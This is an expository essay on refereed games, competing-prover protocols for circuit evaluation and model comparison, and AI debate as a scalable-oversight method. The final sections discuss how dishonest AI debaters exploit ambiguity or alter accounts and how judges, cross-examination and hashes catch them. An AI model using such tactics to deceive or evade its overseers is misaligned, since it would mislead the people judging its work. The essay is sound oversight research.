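Brown-Cohen and colleagues also find that coin tosses don't reduce the number of bits the referee must read for PSPACE. This is consistent with the earlier result about sound bites because the two papers count different bits. Condon and colleagues let the referee read the whole question and count only the bits it reads from the debate, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues also count the bits it reads from the question.

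### Private questions

*Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (Gutoski and Watrous, 2004) defines refereed games so that each prover sees only its own exchange with the referee.

Keeping the messages private lets the referee check one prover's answers against the other's. *Alternation in Interaction* (Kiwi, Lund and colleagues, 1995) uses a simple version of this idea. The referee picks one of two questions at random and puts it to the first prover, then asks the second prover how the first would answer both. The second prover doesn't know which question the first one received, so if it misreports either answer, the referee catches it with a probability of at least one half. If it did know, it could report that answer truthfully and lie about the other. In the paper's model, this works even though the second prover knows the first one's entire strategy.

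Feige and Kilian proved that the referee in a refereed game can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE with one round, and exactly those in EXP with polynomially many rounds. The second result means that the referee can settle some problems outside P, because EXP is known to be larger than P, whereas nobody has proved this for PSPACE.

Feige and Kilian showed that refereed games can settle every problem in EXP, and Koller and Megiddo had already shown that these games can't settle any others. Proving that limit requires an exponential-time algorithm for working out who would win. This is difficult because players who can't see each other's moves may need to randomize, as in rock-paper-scissors. A complete plan for one player has to cover exponentially many situations, and Feigenbaum notes that a random mixture of such plans can be doubly exponential in size. Koller and Megiddo found a way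 to compute the best strategies from the tree of possible games, which is only exponential in size.

Little is known about the cases between these extremes. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) lists the power of a fixed number of rounds greater than one as an open question. The resulting complexity class could be PSPACE, EXP or something between them.

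The table compares refereed games with other kinds of proof that Gutoski describes. NEXP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, and it contains EXP.

| Provers | One round | Polynomially many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One | Less than PSPACE, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses | PSPACE |
| Two competing, with private questions | PSPACE | EXP |
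| Two cooperating, unable to talk to each other | NEXP | NEXP |

Cooperating provers can prove the largest class of problems, but both argue for "yes", so they can't convince the referee of a "no", whereas competing provers can establish either answer. The table also shows that adding a competing prover lets the referee settle in one round what would otherwise take many. This is useful for delegating ordinary computations too, since each round means another wait for an answer.

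### Fingerprints without a hash function

In the hash-based protocol, each prover sends a short fingerprint of a long state. A polynomial can provide such a fingerprint without any assumption about what is hard to compute.

The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The numbers 0 to 6 form a field if one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 7. Suppose the data are the four bits 1, 0, 1, 1, placed at the corners of a square:

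*V*(0,0) = 1, *V*(0,1) = 0, *V*(1,0) = 1, *V*(1,1) = 1.

The only polynomial with these values and a degree of at most one in each variable is *V*(*a*,*b*) = 1 − *b* + *ab*. This polynomial, called the low-degree extension of the four bits, also has a value at each of the other 45 points of the 7-by-7 grid. At (3,5), for example, it is 1 − 5 + 15 = 11, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7.

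If a prover changes the last bit to 0, the polynomial becomes 1 − *b*. The two polynomials differ by *ab*, which is zero only when *a* or *b* is zero, at 13 of the 49 points. Changing one bit out of four therefore changes the other 36 values, so a referee who compares the polynomials at one random point has a 73% chance of noticing.

A larger field makes detection almost certain. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of total degree *D* over a field of size *p* agree on at most a fraction *D*/*p* of the points. With *p* around a million, the two polynomials above agree on at most two points in a million.

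Unlike a hash, this fingerprint works only if the prover doesn't know which point the referee will check. If a cheating prover knew the point was (3,0), it could change the last bit without being caught, because both polynomials equal 1 there. Private questions therefore replace the collision resistance used in the hash-based protocol.

### Checking a circuit layer by layer

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum used low-degree extensions in 2008 to let a weak client delegate a computation to a single prover. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) describes and builds on the 2008 protocol. The computation is a circuit of size *s* with *d* layers, in which each gate takes its two inputs from the layer below. The top layer is the output and the bottom layer is the input. Each layer's gate values have a low-degree extension.

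The protocol starts with the prover's claim about the output and turns a claim about one layer into a claim about the next one down:

1. A gate's value is a simple polynomial in its two inputs, *u* and *v*. For an AND gate it is *uv*, and for an OR gate it is *u* + *v* − *uv*. The value of a layer's extension at any point is therefore a large sum over pairs of gates in the layer below, with coefficients that depend only on the wiring.
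2. The prover and referee use a method called sum-check to reduce the claim about this sum to a claim about one random point. To verify that claim, the referee needs the lower layer's extension at two points.
3. The prover describes the lower layer's extension along a line through both points. The referee picks a random point on the line, which leaves a single claim about a single point.
4. They repeat this for every layer. The last claim is about the input, and the referee checks it by computing the input's extension at that point itself.

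The last step takes time nearly proportional to the length of the input, which may be much less than the size of the circuit.

The four bits above can illustrate sum-check. They add up to 3, but suppose the prover says 4. The referee asks for the sum over *b* with *a* left open, as a polynomial *g*(*a*). The true polynomial is *V*(*a*,0) + *V*(*a*,1) = 1 + *a*, and its values at *a* = 0 and *a* = 1 add up to 3. The prover needs them to add up to 4, so it might send 1 + 2*a*, which agrees with the true polynomial only at *a* = 0. The referee then picks a random value, say *a* = 3. The true polynomial gives 4, while the prover's gives 7, which is 0 in this field. The prover must now defend a new false claim, that *V*(3,0) + *V*(3,1) = 0. The referee handles *b* in the same way and is left with a claim about one value of *V*.

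A cheating prover who knew in advance that the referee would pick *a* = 0 could send 1 + 2*a* without being caught. The referee must therefore wait for each polynomial before it reveals its next random choice. Each variable in each layer takes a round, so the protocol needs *d* · polylog(*s*) rounds, where polylog(*s*) stands for some fixed power of log *s*. A circuit with a million layers would take many millions of rounds.

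### How a second prover saves rounds

A referee with one prover can't send all its questions at once, because the later questions would reveal its earlier random choices. With two provers, it can tell each one only some of those choices.

In Kol and Raz's version, the referee picks a random curve and a secret point on it. It sends the curve to one prover, which replies with a polynomial giving the layer's values along the curve. It sends only the point to the other prover. The first prover doesn't know where on the curve the referee will check its polynomial. The referee splits the steps of sum-check between the provers in a similar way, so that neither learns where the referee will test its answers. The referee can then prepare the questions for all the layers in advance and send them in a single round.

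When the answers arrive, the referee works upwards from the input. It first computes the input's extension at one point and uses this value to check a polynomial from one prover. If the polynomial passes, the referee uses it to get the value for checking a polynomial from the other prover, and so on up to the output. The referee stops at the first polynomial that fails. The earlier polynomials were correct with high probability, so the prover who sent the failing one must be dishonest, and the referee accepts the other prover's answer.

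Two different polynomials agree at only a few points of the field, so a false one passes with probability at most 1/log *s*, or about 2.5% for a circuit with a trillion wires. Kol and Raz mention a method by Canetti and colleagues that reduces such errors by running many copies of the protocol in parallel.

Canetti and colleagues independently found a similar one-round protocol with statistical soundness. It uses *d* · polylog(*s*) bits of communication and applies to log-space uniform circuits, meaning circuits whose wiring a program can describe using very little memory.

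The regularity matters because the referee needs the coefficients that describe the circuit's wiring. In an irregular circuit, computing them could take as long as the delegated computation itself. In a regular one, Kol and Raz have the referee ask both provers for the coefficients. If the provers disagree about a coefficient, the referee settles the dispute with a smaller refereed game like Feige and Kilian's, which fits into the same round.

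Programs on a blockchain can't keep data secret, so they could act as the referee in the hash-based protocol but not in this one, which requires secrecy.

### Trading rounds for communication

For a deep circuit, *d* · polylog(*s*) is a lot of data to exchange in one round. Kol and Raz show that a few more rounds reduce it sharply. With *r* rounds, their protocol uses

*d*<sup>1/*r*</sup> · polylog(*s*) bits.

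The *r*-round protocol first searches the circuit's layers, much as bisection searches a program's steps. In each of the first *r* − 1 rounds, the referee divides the remaining layers into about 2*d*<sup>1/*r*</sup> groups and compares the provers' fingerprints at the boundaries. In the last round, the referee runs the one-round protocol on the few layers left.

The table shows what this means for a circuit with about a million layers (2<sup>20</sup>).

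| Rounds | *d*<sup>1/*r*</sup> | Most layers left for the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | All of them |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 32 | 64 |
| 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few extra rounds. If the circuit has a trillion wires (2<sup>40</sup>), log *s* is 40, so after four rounds *d*<sup>1/*r*</sup> is smaller than log *s*. In general, Kol and Raz reach this point in *r* = O(log *d* / log log *s*) rounds.

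But the polylog factor is very large. By a rough count, the degrees and field size in Kol and Raz's proof allow up to about 760 megabytes of messages per layer for a circuit of this size. One round could then require 800 terabytes, and four rounds about 49 gigabytes. The hash-based protocol needed about seven kilobytes for a million steps with eight gigabytes of memory. The proof is meant to show how the communication grows, and a practical version would need much smaller messages.

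The formula also helps explain Feige and Kilian's two theorems. A computation in PSPACE can be written as a circuit of exponential size but polynomial depth. Both *d* and polylog(*s*) are then polynomial in the length of the question, so one round is enough. A computation in EXP may need a circuit of exponential depth as well. One round would then require exponentially many bits, but with polynomially many rounds, a search over the layers reduces the communication to a polynomial amount, much as bisection does for an ordinary program.

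### The link to circuit lower bounds

If every function with a small circuit has an efficient protocol, then proving that a particular function has no such protocol also proves that it has no small circuit. Proving that specific functions need large circuits is one of the hardest problems in complexity theory.

Kol and Raz apply this idea to a model proposed by Aaronson and Wigderson. Two players each hold half of the input, and two competing provers who know all of it argue about the value of a function. The players can use the protocol above almost unchanged. A low-degree extension is a sum of contributions from the input bits, so each player adds up the contributions from their own half, and one sends the other a single number.

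If a function has a circuit of size *s* and depth *d*, the players can therefore compute it in one round with *d* · polylog(*s*) bits. The class NC contains the functions with circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth, roughly those that many processors working together can compute very quickly. These functions need only a polylogarithmic number of bits, so proving that every one-round protocol for a function needs more bits than that would show that the function isn't in NC. Kol and Raz suggest this approach because it replaces a question about all possible circuits with a simpler one about messages.

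Brown-Cohen and colleagues find a similar link for the number of bits a judge must read. If a circuit with *s* gates computes a function, a debate can decide that function with the judge reading at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. Proving that some function in P requires log₂ *n* + 6 bits would therefore show that its circuits need at least 8*n* gates. That would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity, because the best lower bound they cite for an explicit function is about 5*n*.

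## Choosing between two black-box models with competing provers

The protocols described so far establish what a known program outputs on a known input. A referee can't use them to determine which of two models makes better predictions, because that also depends on facts outside both programs. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti and colleagues use two competing provers to make this comparison, and their method works even if the referee can't analyse either model's code.

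In their example, a researcher has two AI models that predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction often requires making and purifying the proteins, then imaging them with an electron microscope. The researcher can run either model on any protein and specify which proteins matter, but can do very few experiments. The provers could be two companies, each promoting one of the models.

### Two kinds of slack

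Let an input *x* be a string of *d* bits, so there are 2<sup>*d*</sup> possible inputs. The ground truth *f*(*x*) is the correct answer, and *h*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) and *h*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) are the models' predictions. A distribution *D* gives each input a probability. The loss *L*(*h*) of a model *h* is the average distance between its predictions and the ground truth, weighted by *D*. With zero-one loss, a wrong prediction counts as 1 and a right one as 0, so the loss is the error rate.

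*If at least one prover is honest, then with probability at least 1 − β the referee picks a model h with L(h) ≤ α · min(L(h<sub>0</sub>), L(h<sub>1</sub>)) + η.*

α is the multiplicative slack and η is the additive slack. Suppose the first model is wrong on 1 input in a billion and the second is wrong on 3 in a billion. If α = 1 and η is 1%, either choice is acceptable. If α = 2 and η = 0, the referee has to pick the first model.

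Canetti and colleagues focus on the case without additive slack. They point out that tiny differences can matter in medicine and finance, and that additive slack weakens competition. A company whose model is already within η of perfect has no reason to improve it, because the referee can't tell the improved model from the old one.

Testing the models on random inputs works badly when errors are this rare. If the two models never err on the same input, they disagree on 4 inputs in a billion, and the referee would need about 250 million random inputs to find one disagreement.

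### Certifying a sum

The provers can find the disagreements, but the referee needs a way to check that they aren't hiding any. The main tool is a protocol called certifiable sum. It establishes the total of a function *t* over all 2<sup>*d*</sup> inputs, although the referee can only look up *t* one input at a time. To check a total claimed by prover A:

1. A states the total over all inputs, the total over inputs that begin with 0, and the total over inputs that begin with 1.
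2. The referee checks that the two halves add up to the whole and passes the numbers to B.
3. B names a half whose total is false. If both are right, B names the first half.
4. A splits that half by the next bit, and they repeat this until one input is left.
5. The referee looks up *t* for that input and accepts A's total only if the value matches A's claim.

The provers then swap roles, and the referee uses a total that has passed. Suppose there are four inputs:

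| Input | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The true total is 8, with halves of 1 and 7. If A claims 9, it might report halves of 1 and 8. B names the second half. A has to split 8 between the last two inputs and reports 4 and 4. B names input 11, and the referee looks it up and finds 3. As in Irving and colleagues' debate about counting primes, A can move the error but can't remove it. If A is honest and B cheats, the search always ends at a value that A reported correctly, whatever B objects to.

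Certifiable sum needs no hash function or secret questions, and with one honest prover it never gives a wrong total, even if the other has unlimited computing power. For inputs of 100 bits, the referee needs 200 rounds and looks up two values of *t*.

### Sampling the disagreements

To compare the models, let *t*(*x*) be the probability of *x* if the models disagree on *x*, and 0 if they agree. Read as percentages, the table above then describes two models that agree only on input 01, which has a probability of 92%. The referee draws a random disagreement as follows:

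1. It gets the total of *t* by certifiable sum, here 8, and picks a random whole number *p* from 1 to 8.
2. Each prover names the input at which the running total first reaches *p*. The running totals are 1, 1, 5 and 8, so for *p* = 3 the answer is input 10.
3. For each input the provers name, the referee uses certifiable sum to get the total of all earlier inputs. It accepts the input if that total is below *p* and adding the input's own value brings it to *p* or more.

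If a cheating prover names input 11 instead, the referee rejects the answer because the earlier inputs add up to 5, which isn't below 3. Only one input can pass for each *p*, and the honest prover names it, so a cheating prover can't influence the sample. The referee therefore draws the three disagreements with the correct probabilities of 1/8, 4/8 and 3/8. Rounding real probabilities to a fixed number of digits shifts these figures slightly, but the referee can make the shift as small as it likes with little extra work.

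The referee then compares both models with the ground truth on the sampled inputs and picks the one with fewer errors. For yes-or-no predictions, exactly one model is wrong at each disagreement, and inputs on which the models agree add the same amount to both losses. So if the worse model's loss is more than 1 + ε times the better one's, the better model is wrong on less than 1/(2 + ε) of the disagreements. In the example with 1 and 3 errors in a billion, it is wrong on a quarter of them. A sample of fixed size can detect this, however rare the disagreements are. For an error probability of 1%, the sample size in the proof is about 660 inputs when ε = 1 and about 32,000 when ε = 0.1.

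The referee can leave nearly all the experiments to the provers. It asks both for the ground truth at each sampled input. The first time their answers differ, it runs that experiment itself, identifies the liar and relies on the other prover from then on. Canetti and colleagues extend this method to queries to the models and the distribution, so the referee makes at most one query of any kind.

This last step requires a deterministic ground truth. Laboratory measurements are noisy, so two honest laboratories could report different values, and the referee's experiment might lead the referee to blame the wrong one. A researcher would need to allow for measurement error, as in the protocols for graphics processors.

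### Losses other than right or wrong

Some errors are worse than others. For example, two models that predict how strongly proteins bind might differ slightly on most proteins, while one is very wrong about a single protein. Checking a randomly chosen disagreement would probably miss that protein, even if it accounts for most of the loss.

Canetti and colleagues therefore have the referee sample each input in proportion to its probability multiplied by the distance between the two models' predictions. If the predictions are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. The referee calculates each model's share of their combined error on each sampled input, then picks the model with the smaller average share.

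This guarantees a loss within a factor of 3 + ε of the better model's, instead of 1 + ε. Suppose the better model has an average error of 1 and the worse one more than 3 + ε. Their predictions are then more than 2 + ε apart on average, so the better model's average error is less than 1/(2 + ε) of that gap, which is under half. If the worse model's error were only 2, the predictions might be just 1 apart on average, and the argument would fail.

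The proof uses the triangle inequality, so the measure of error has to be a metric. Squared error, a common choice in machine learning, isn't a metric, because the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

### The cost with two provers, one or none

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2020) studied how a single prover could help in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. In their method, adapted to this task, the referee sends the prover about 1/η² random inputs to label. The referee already knows the labels for about 1/η of these, but the prover doesn't know which, so the referee can use them to check the prover's work.

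The table compares the number of ground-truth queries for zero-one loss, leaving out constant factors.

| Help | Slack allowed | Referee's queries | Each prover's queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | η | 1/η² | |
| One prover | η | 1/η | 1/η² |
| Two provers | η | 1 | 1/η² |
| None | η and 1 + ε | 1 + 1/ε² | |
| Two provers | η and 1 + ε | 1 | 1 + 1/ε² |
| Two provers | 1 + ε only | 1 | 1 + 1/ε² |

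For η = 1%, these figures come to 10,000 queries without help, 100 with one prover and 1 with two. However, somebody still has to run the experiments. Part of the reduction in the lower rows comes from testing only the inputs on which the models disagree. A referee can do that alone if disagreements are common enough to find. The referee must run both models on about (1 + 1/ε²)/η random inputs, but needs the ground truth for only a few of them.

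Without additive slack, the referee needs the provers, because the models might differ on only one of the 2<sup>*d*</sup> inputs. One prover wouldn't be enough, because it could deny that the models differ there and nobody would contradict it. According to Canetti and colleagues, a referee with one prover would need the ground truth at almost every input to get a comparable guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues found a class of functions for which verifying a single prover's result takes about as many samples as learning the function without help.

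### What the referee must be able to look up

One query is enough only if the referee can choose it. Suppose the researcher instead gets experimental results for random proteins. One model always predicts "no interaction". The other does the same except for one protein, which is drawn with probability η. The ground truth matches one of the two models, and a cheating prover behaves exactly as an honest one would if the ground truth matched the other model. Even with both models' code, the researcher can't tell which prover is honest until that protein is drawn, which takes about 1/η samples.

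The referee also needs to know the distribution. Suppose it can query the ground truth anywhere but can only draw random samples from the distribution. Each model is wrong about a different protein, and only one of the two proteins occurs, with probability η. The provers disagree about which one occurs, and the referee again needs about 1/η samples to find out. With no additive slack, no fixed number of samples is enough in either case.

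The protein researcher can meet the second condition by writing down a distribution. A hospital that wants to compare two diagnostic models usually can't, because it has scans from past patients but no formula for the probability of a particular scan. Canetti and colleagues mention medical imaging as a use that needs high precision, but such a hospital would have to accept some additive slack.

### How long the provers must run

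An honest prover has to know the total weight of the disagreements in any part of the input space. If it can only run the models, this takes exponential time. Suppose each model answers "yes" to only one secret input, chosen at random, and the ground truth matches one of the models. Nobody can tell which model is correct until they query one of the two secret inputs. Finding one takes a number of queries proportional to 2<sup>*d*</sup>, or around 10<sup>30</sup> for *d* = 100, and this bound doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

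Provers who can read the models' code might be faster. To show that there are limits here too, Canetti and colleagues use 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a formula. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*", each with at most three variables. They show that anyone with a refereed learning protocol could solve 3-SAT:

1. Given a formula φ, let one model be "φ and *x*<sub>1</sub> is true" and the other "φ and *x*<sub>1</sub> is false".
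2. Toss a coin to choose which of the two is the ground truth, simulate the provers and the referee, and note whether the referee picks the right model.
3. Repeat this many times. If φ has a solution, the models differ and one has no loss, so the referee must be right at least two-thirds of the time. If φ has no solution, both models always answer "no", and the referee is right half the time.

Let *T*<sub>SAT</sub>(*d*, *m*) be the time that the best randomized algorithm needs for 3-SAT with *d* variables and *m* clauses. By the theorem, the provers or the referee must run for at least about *T*<sub>SAT</sub>(*d*, *m* − 1)/*m* steps. This holds for any multiplicative slack, even a factor of a million.

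The theorem doesn't specify how large *T*<sub>SAT</sub> is. In March 2026, Canetti and colleagues could rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some constant *c* > 0. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it, as did Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2<sup>O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)</sup>, up to a polynomial factor.

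The theorem is still correct, because it is stated in terms of *T*<sub>SAT</sub>, but it no longer implies that the provers need exponential time. They don't need it for models written as 3-SAT formulas with all inputs equally likely, because the new algorithms also count solutions. The number of inputs on which two formulas disagree is the sum of their solution counts minus twice the number of solutions they share. An honest prover can get every number it needs from such counts.

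Sum-check with a single prover doesn't allow this as directly, because its prover must compute weighted sums that depend on the referee's random field elements, as Goenka and Jhanwar (2026) explain in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT*. They had to adapt the new algorithms to these sums, and got a faster prover only for formulas with few clauses.

Weaker assumptions still give strong bounds. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It shows that this hypothesis is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2<sup>*n*<sup>0.99</sup></sup> steps, or with any other exponent below 1 in place of 0.99. For *n* = 1,000, *n*<sup>0.99</sup> is about 933, only slightly less than *n*. The paper also lists a hypothesis about formulas with clauses of any length, which the new algorithms do not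 refute. The reduction above does not rely on the clauses being short, so it works for these formulas too.

The table shows what each assumption implies when the provers can read the code and the referee runs in polynomial time. The reduction is randomized, so the assumptions have to cover randomized algorithms.

| Assumption | Status | Time the provers need |
|---|---|---|
| ETH | Refuted | 2<sup>*cd*</sup> for some *c* > 0 |
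| Satisfiability Hypothesis | Open | More than 2<sup>*d*<sup>0.99</sup></sup> |
| 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm | Open | More than any polynomial |
| Formulas with long clauses need nearly 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps | Open | More than 2<sup>0.99*d*</sup>, for models written as such formulas |

The refutation has no practical effect on provers. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's approach can't gain anything on general formulas with fewer than about 2<sup>6,000</sup> variables. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat the method practical SAT solvers already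 use.

### Models that depend on few inputs

All these bounds are for the worst case, but provers can be efficient if the models have a simple structure. A *j*-junta is a function of *d* bits whose value depends on only *j* of them. If both models are *j*-juntas, at most 2*j* bits are relevant, and the provers need to try only the settings of those bits. That takes about 2<sup>2*j*</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>*d*</sup>, and 2<sup>2*j*</sup> is polynomial in *d* when *j* is proportional to log *d*.

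For example, suppose each model reads 1,000 bits but depends on only 10 of them, and all inputs are equally likely. The provers run each model on at most about a million inputs. A referee without provers might need around a thousand queries, even if it knew which bits mattered, because the models could differ on just one of the 2<sup>10</sup> settings of those bits. With provers, the referee's work does not grow with 2<sup>*j*</sup>.

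The referee can learn from the provers which bits matter. For each relevant bit, a prover sends two inputs that differ only in that bit and on which the model gives different answers, and the referee checks this by running the model twice. A dishonest prover can't make an irrelevant bit look relevant, and the honest prover identifies all the bits that matter.

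## Debate as refereed delegation with human judgment

In the protocols described so far, the referee settles a dispute by executing one instruction, running one operator of a neural network or doing one experiment, whereas in AI debate it asks a person a question. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies how much of refereed delegation still works when some steps of the computation are human judgments.

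Their main example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher writes a plan:

1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, and keep only randomized controlled trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks.
3. Combine the results with a standard statistical model.
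4. Measure how the studies differ from one another and look for the causes.

A computer can do the statistics, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgment. If the search finds 1,000 studies, a person checking an AI system's entire review has to make about 1,000 such judgments. In a debate, one AI system, Alice, carries out the plan and writes down every step, including what she expects a human expert to say about each study. A second system, Bob, may object to one step, and a person checks only that step.

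| | Refereed delegation | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| What the provers carry out | A program | Written instructions, some of which call for human judgment |
| What the dispute comes down to | One instruction | One step of the written instructions |
| How the referee settles it | Executes the instruction | Asks a person, if the step calls for judgment |
| What holds a prover to its account | A hash of each state | Answers from independent copies of the debater |
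| Why one side is honest | The client assumes it or pays for it | Training rewards each debater for beating the other |

The researcher's plan takes the place of the program. Its steps, like a program's, come in a fixed order and use the results of earlier steps. Everyone must also agree on the plan before the debate starts. If it is vague, two honest debaters may carry it out differently, just as two honest provers with different compilers produce different traces.

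A disputed step might be "Study 212 has a clear flaw, so I leave it out." The judge can check this without looking at the other 999 studies. In delegation, the referee knows what an instruction should do because the machine's definition specifies it. Debate has no such definition, so the theory treats whatever the human judge would say as the right answer.

The last row of the table matters most for safety. As in Feige and Kilian's refereed games, one debater's gain is the other's loss, and the one with the right answer should have a winning strategy. Training two models against each other should favour honest arguments if it finds this strategy. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that this will always happen. They point out that debate needs two systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which is truthful.

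Bob also has a harder job than an honest prover in delegation, because he has to find Alice's error. In delegation, the referee compares the two provers' hashes, so the honest prover never has to know where the other one went wrong. In debate, only Alice writes out the computation. Bob can find her error by carrying out the plan himself and comparing the results, as long as he can predict people's answers as well as she can.

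The human judge takes part only in training. When someone later uses the system, Alice and Bob still debate, but nobody rules on the outcome. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' scheme, the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. This limits the human work, but users then depend on Bob having learned to object whenever something is wrong.

### Why the judge is an oracle

In the theory, both the debaters and the judge may query the oracle that represents human judgment. A debater's query stands for the model's prediction of what a person would say, based on what it has learned about people. An actual person answers the judge's queries, so only those count as human work.

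According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgment as a black box of this kind, because nobody can write it as a program. Treating it as a black box rules out some of the strongest tools in the theory of interactive proofs.

Sum-check, the method for verifying a circuit layer by layer, can fail when a gate stands for a human judgment. It replaces true and false with numbers in a finite field and tests the computation at random points of that field. This is easy for an AND gate, because the polynomial *uv* is defined when *u* is 3 as well as when it is 0 or 1. But suppose a gate stands for the question "Does this study have a clear flaw?", with the study written as a string of bits. The referee might then have to ask about a nonexistent study whose first bit is 3.

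A polynomial that matches the person's answers to all real questions does exist, but the referee can't work out its other values. In the earlier example with four bits at the corners of a square, the value at the point (3,5), modulo 7, is

*V*(0,0) + 4*V*(0,1) + 2*V*(1,0) + *V*(1,1),

which depends on all four bits. If each question is 1,000 bits long, the value at a typical point depends on the answers to all 2<sup>1000</sup> possible questions. A prover could claim to know this value, but the referee would have no way to check it.

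A result relativizes if it remains true when every party can query the same oracle, for any choice of oracle. IP = PSPACE, the theorem that a single prover can establish everything in PSPACE, does not relativize. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that it is false for some oracles, so no new proof could extend it to all of them. The same is true of the PCP theorem, which provides proofs that a reader can check by looking at a few randomly chosen bits.

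An example shows why one prover isn't enough. Suppose a plan contains 1,000 questions and its result is "yes" only if every answer is yes. If a single prover lies about one answer, the judge can catch the lie only by asking that question, and a judge who asks ten at random has a 1% chance of doing so. A second prover who knows the answers can point to the lie, so the judge needs to ask only one question. Chen and colleagues describe the same difficulty in general and cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover protocol works for every computation with an oracle.

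Bisection relativizes because the search doesn't depend on what happens inside a step. The referee only has to carry out one step at the end, which could be adding two numbers or asking a person about a study. The PSPACE theorem for debate relativizes for a similar reason, since the players' moves stay the same when the judge consults an oracle at the end. Feige and Kilian's one-round protocol and Kol and Raz's protocol both use algebra, so neither carries over to human judgment.

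Irving now works at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose alignment team holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. A safety method that works only when the judge is a known circuit offers no assurance when the judge is a person. The team's requirement is a rule of thumb, and it doesn't apply when the judge can be software with known code. Li and colleagues also think it implausible that the algebraic methods could be adapted to people, because someone would have to "read the code" of human judgment. But they suggest that protocols could be improved by assuming slightly more about the judge than that it is a black box, and Chen and colleagues have found single-prover protocols for two special cases.

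### Bisection with a human judge

In the PSPACE theorem, the debaters have unlimited computing power, and an honest debater may need it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate to remove this requirement. The honest debater must run in polynomial time, and the judge in much less, while the dishonest debater may still have unlimited computing power.

Their definition covers yes-or-no questions, with Alice arguing for yes and Bob for no. If the answer is yes and Alice is honest, she must win with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does. If the answer is no and Bob is honest, Alice must win with probability at most *s*, whatever she does. Here *c* is above one half and *s* is below it. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the protocols below achieve *c* = 1 and *s* = 0, so the honest side never loses.

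The simplest protocol is the midpoint game described earlier for PSPACE, with debaters who carry out the plan. Alice supplies the midpoint states, and Bob does the work himself to find out which half to dispute. When one step is left, the judge checks it, consulting a person if the step requires human judgment.

For the caffeine review, the state is the position in the list of studies and the notes on the studies accepted so far. With 1,024 studies, ten rounds narrow the dispute to a single study. Suppose Alice's notes list 61 accepted studies both before and after study 212, because she rejected it for what she says is a clear flaw. If the human judge sees no such flaw, Alice loses.

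Suppose the plan takes *T* steps and its state takes up *S* bits. As in delegation, Bob reruns ever shorter parts, which takes fewer than *T* steps in total. Both debaters need time O(*T* log *T*), where the logarithm comes from keeping track of the position in memory. The judge needs time O(*S* log *T*) and a constant number of oracle queries, however long the plan is.

The judge needs a long time because it must read a complete state in every round. If the notes fill 20 pages, the judge reads 200 pages over ten rounds. In the hash-based refereed mechanism of Kong and colleagues, the referee's work grows only with log *T* + log *S*. But that mechanism assumes the prover can't find hash collisions, while this debate protocol works even against an opponent who can break any hash function.

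Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare their result with the best single-prover protocol they know of for such computations, by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum. In that protocol, the verifier's running time grows with *S*² instead of *S*, and the protocol is far more complicated. It also relies on theorems that don't relativize, so it can't handle the question about study 212.

### Questioning independent copies

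The judge has less to read if it can look up single entries in Alice's account, but then Alice could change the account once she learns where the dispute is. Delegation protocols prevent this with hashes, and a debate judge can guard against it by questioning several copies of the same debater.

The method came out of experiments with people. In late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people debate tricky physics questions before non-expert judges (*Writeup*). One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Debaters had only 250 characters for an argument, which led to ambiguity. Dishonest debaters took advantage of this by saying they had meant something else when the other side attacked a claim.

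Barnes and colleagues therefore introduced cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from just after it made the claim. This copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't choose the meaning that later proved convenient. If different copies give conflicting answers, the debater can show those answers to the judge. People can't be copied, so the experimenters approximated this with teams of two. With a language model, running the model again without the later messages is enough.

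In the version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debate takes one exchange, as in the cross-examination of a circuit. Alice writes out every step of the plan, and Bob points to one step he considers wrong and the earlier entries it depends on. The judge reads only those entries and asks a person at most one question.

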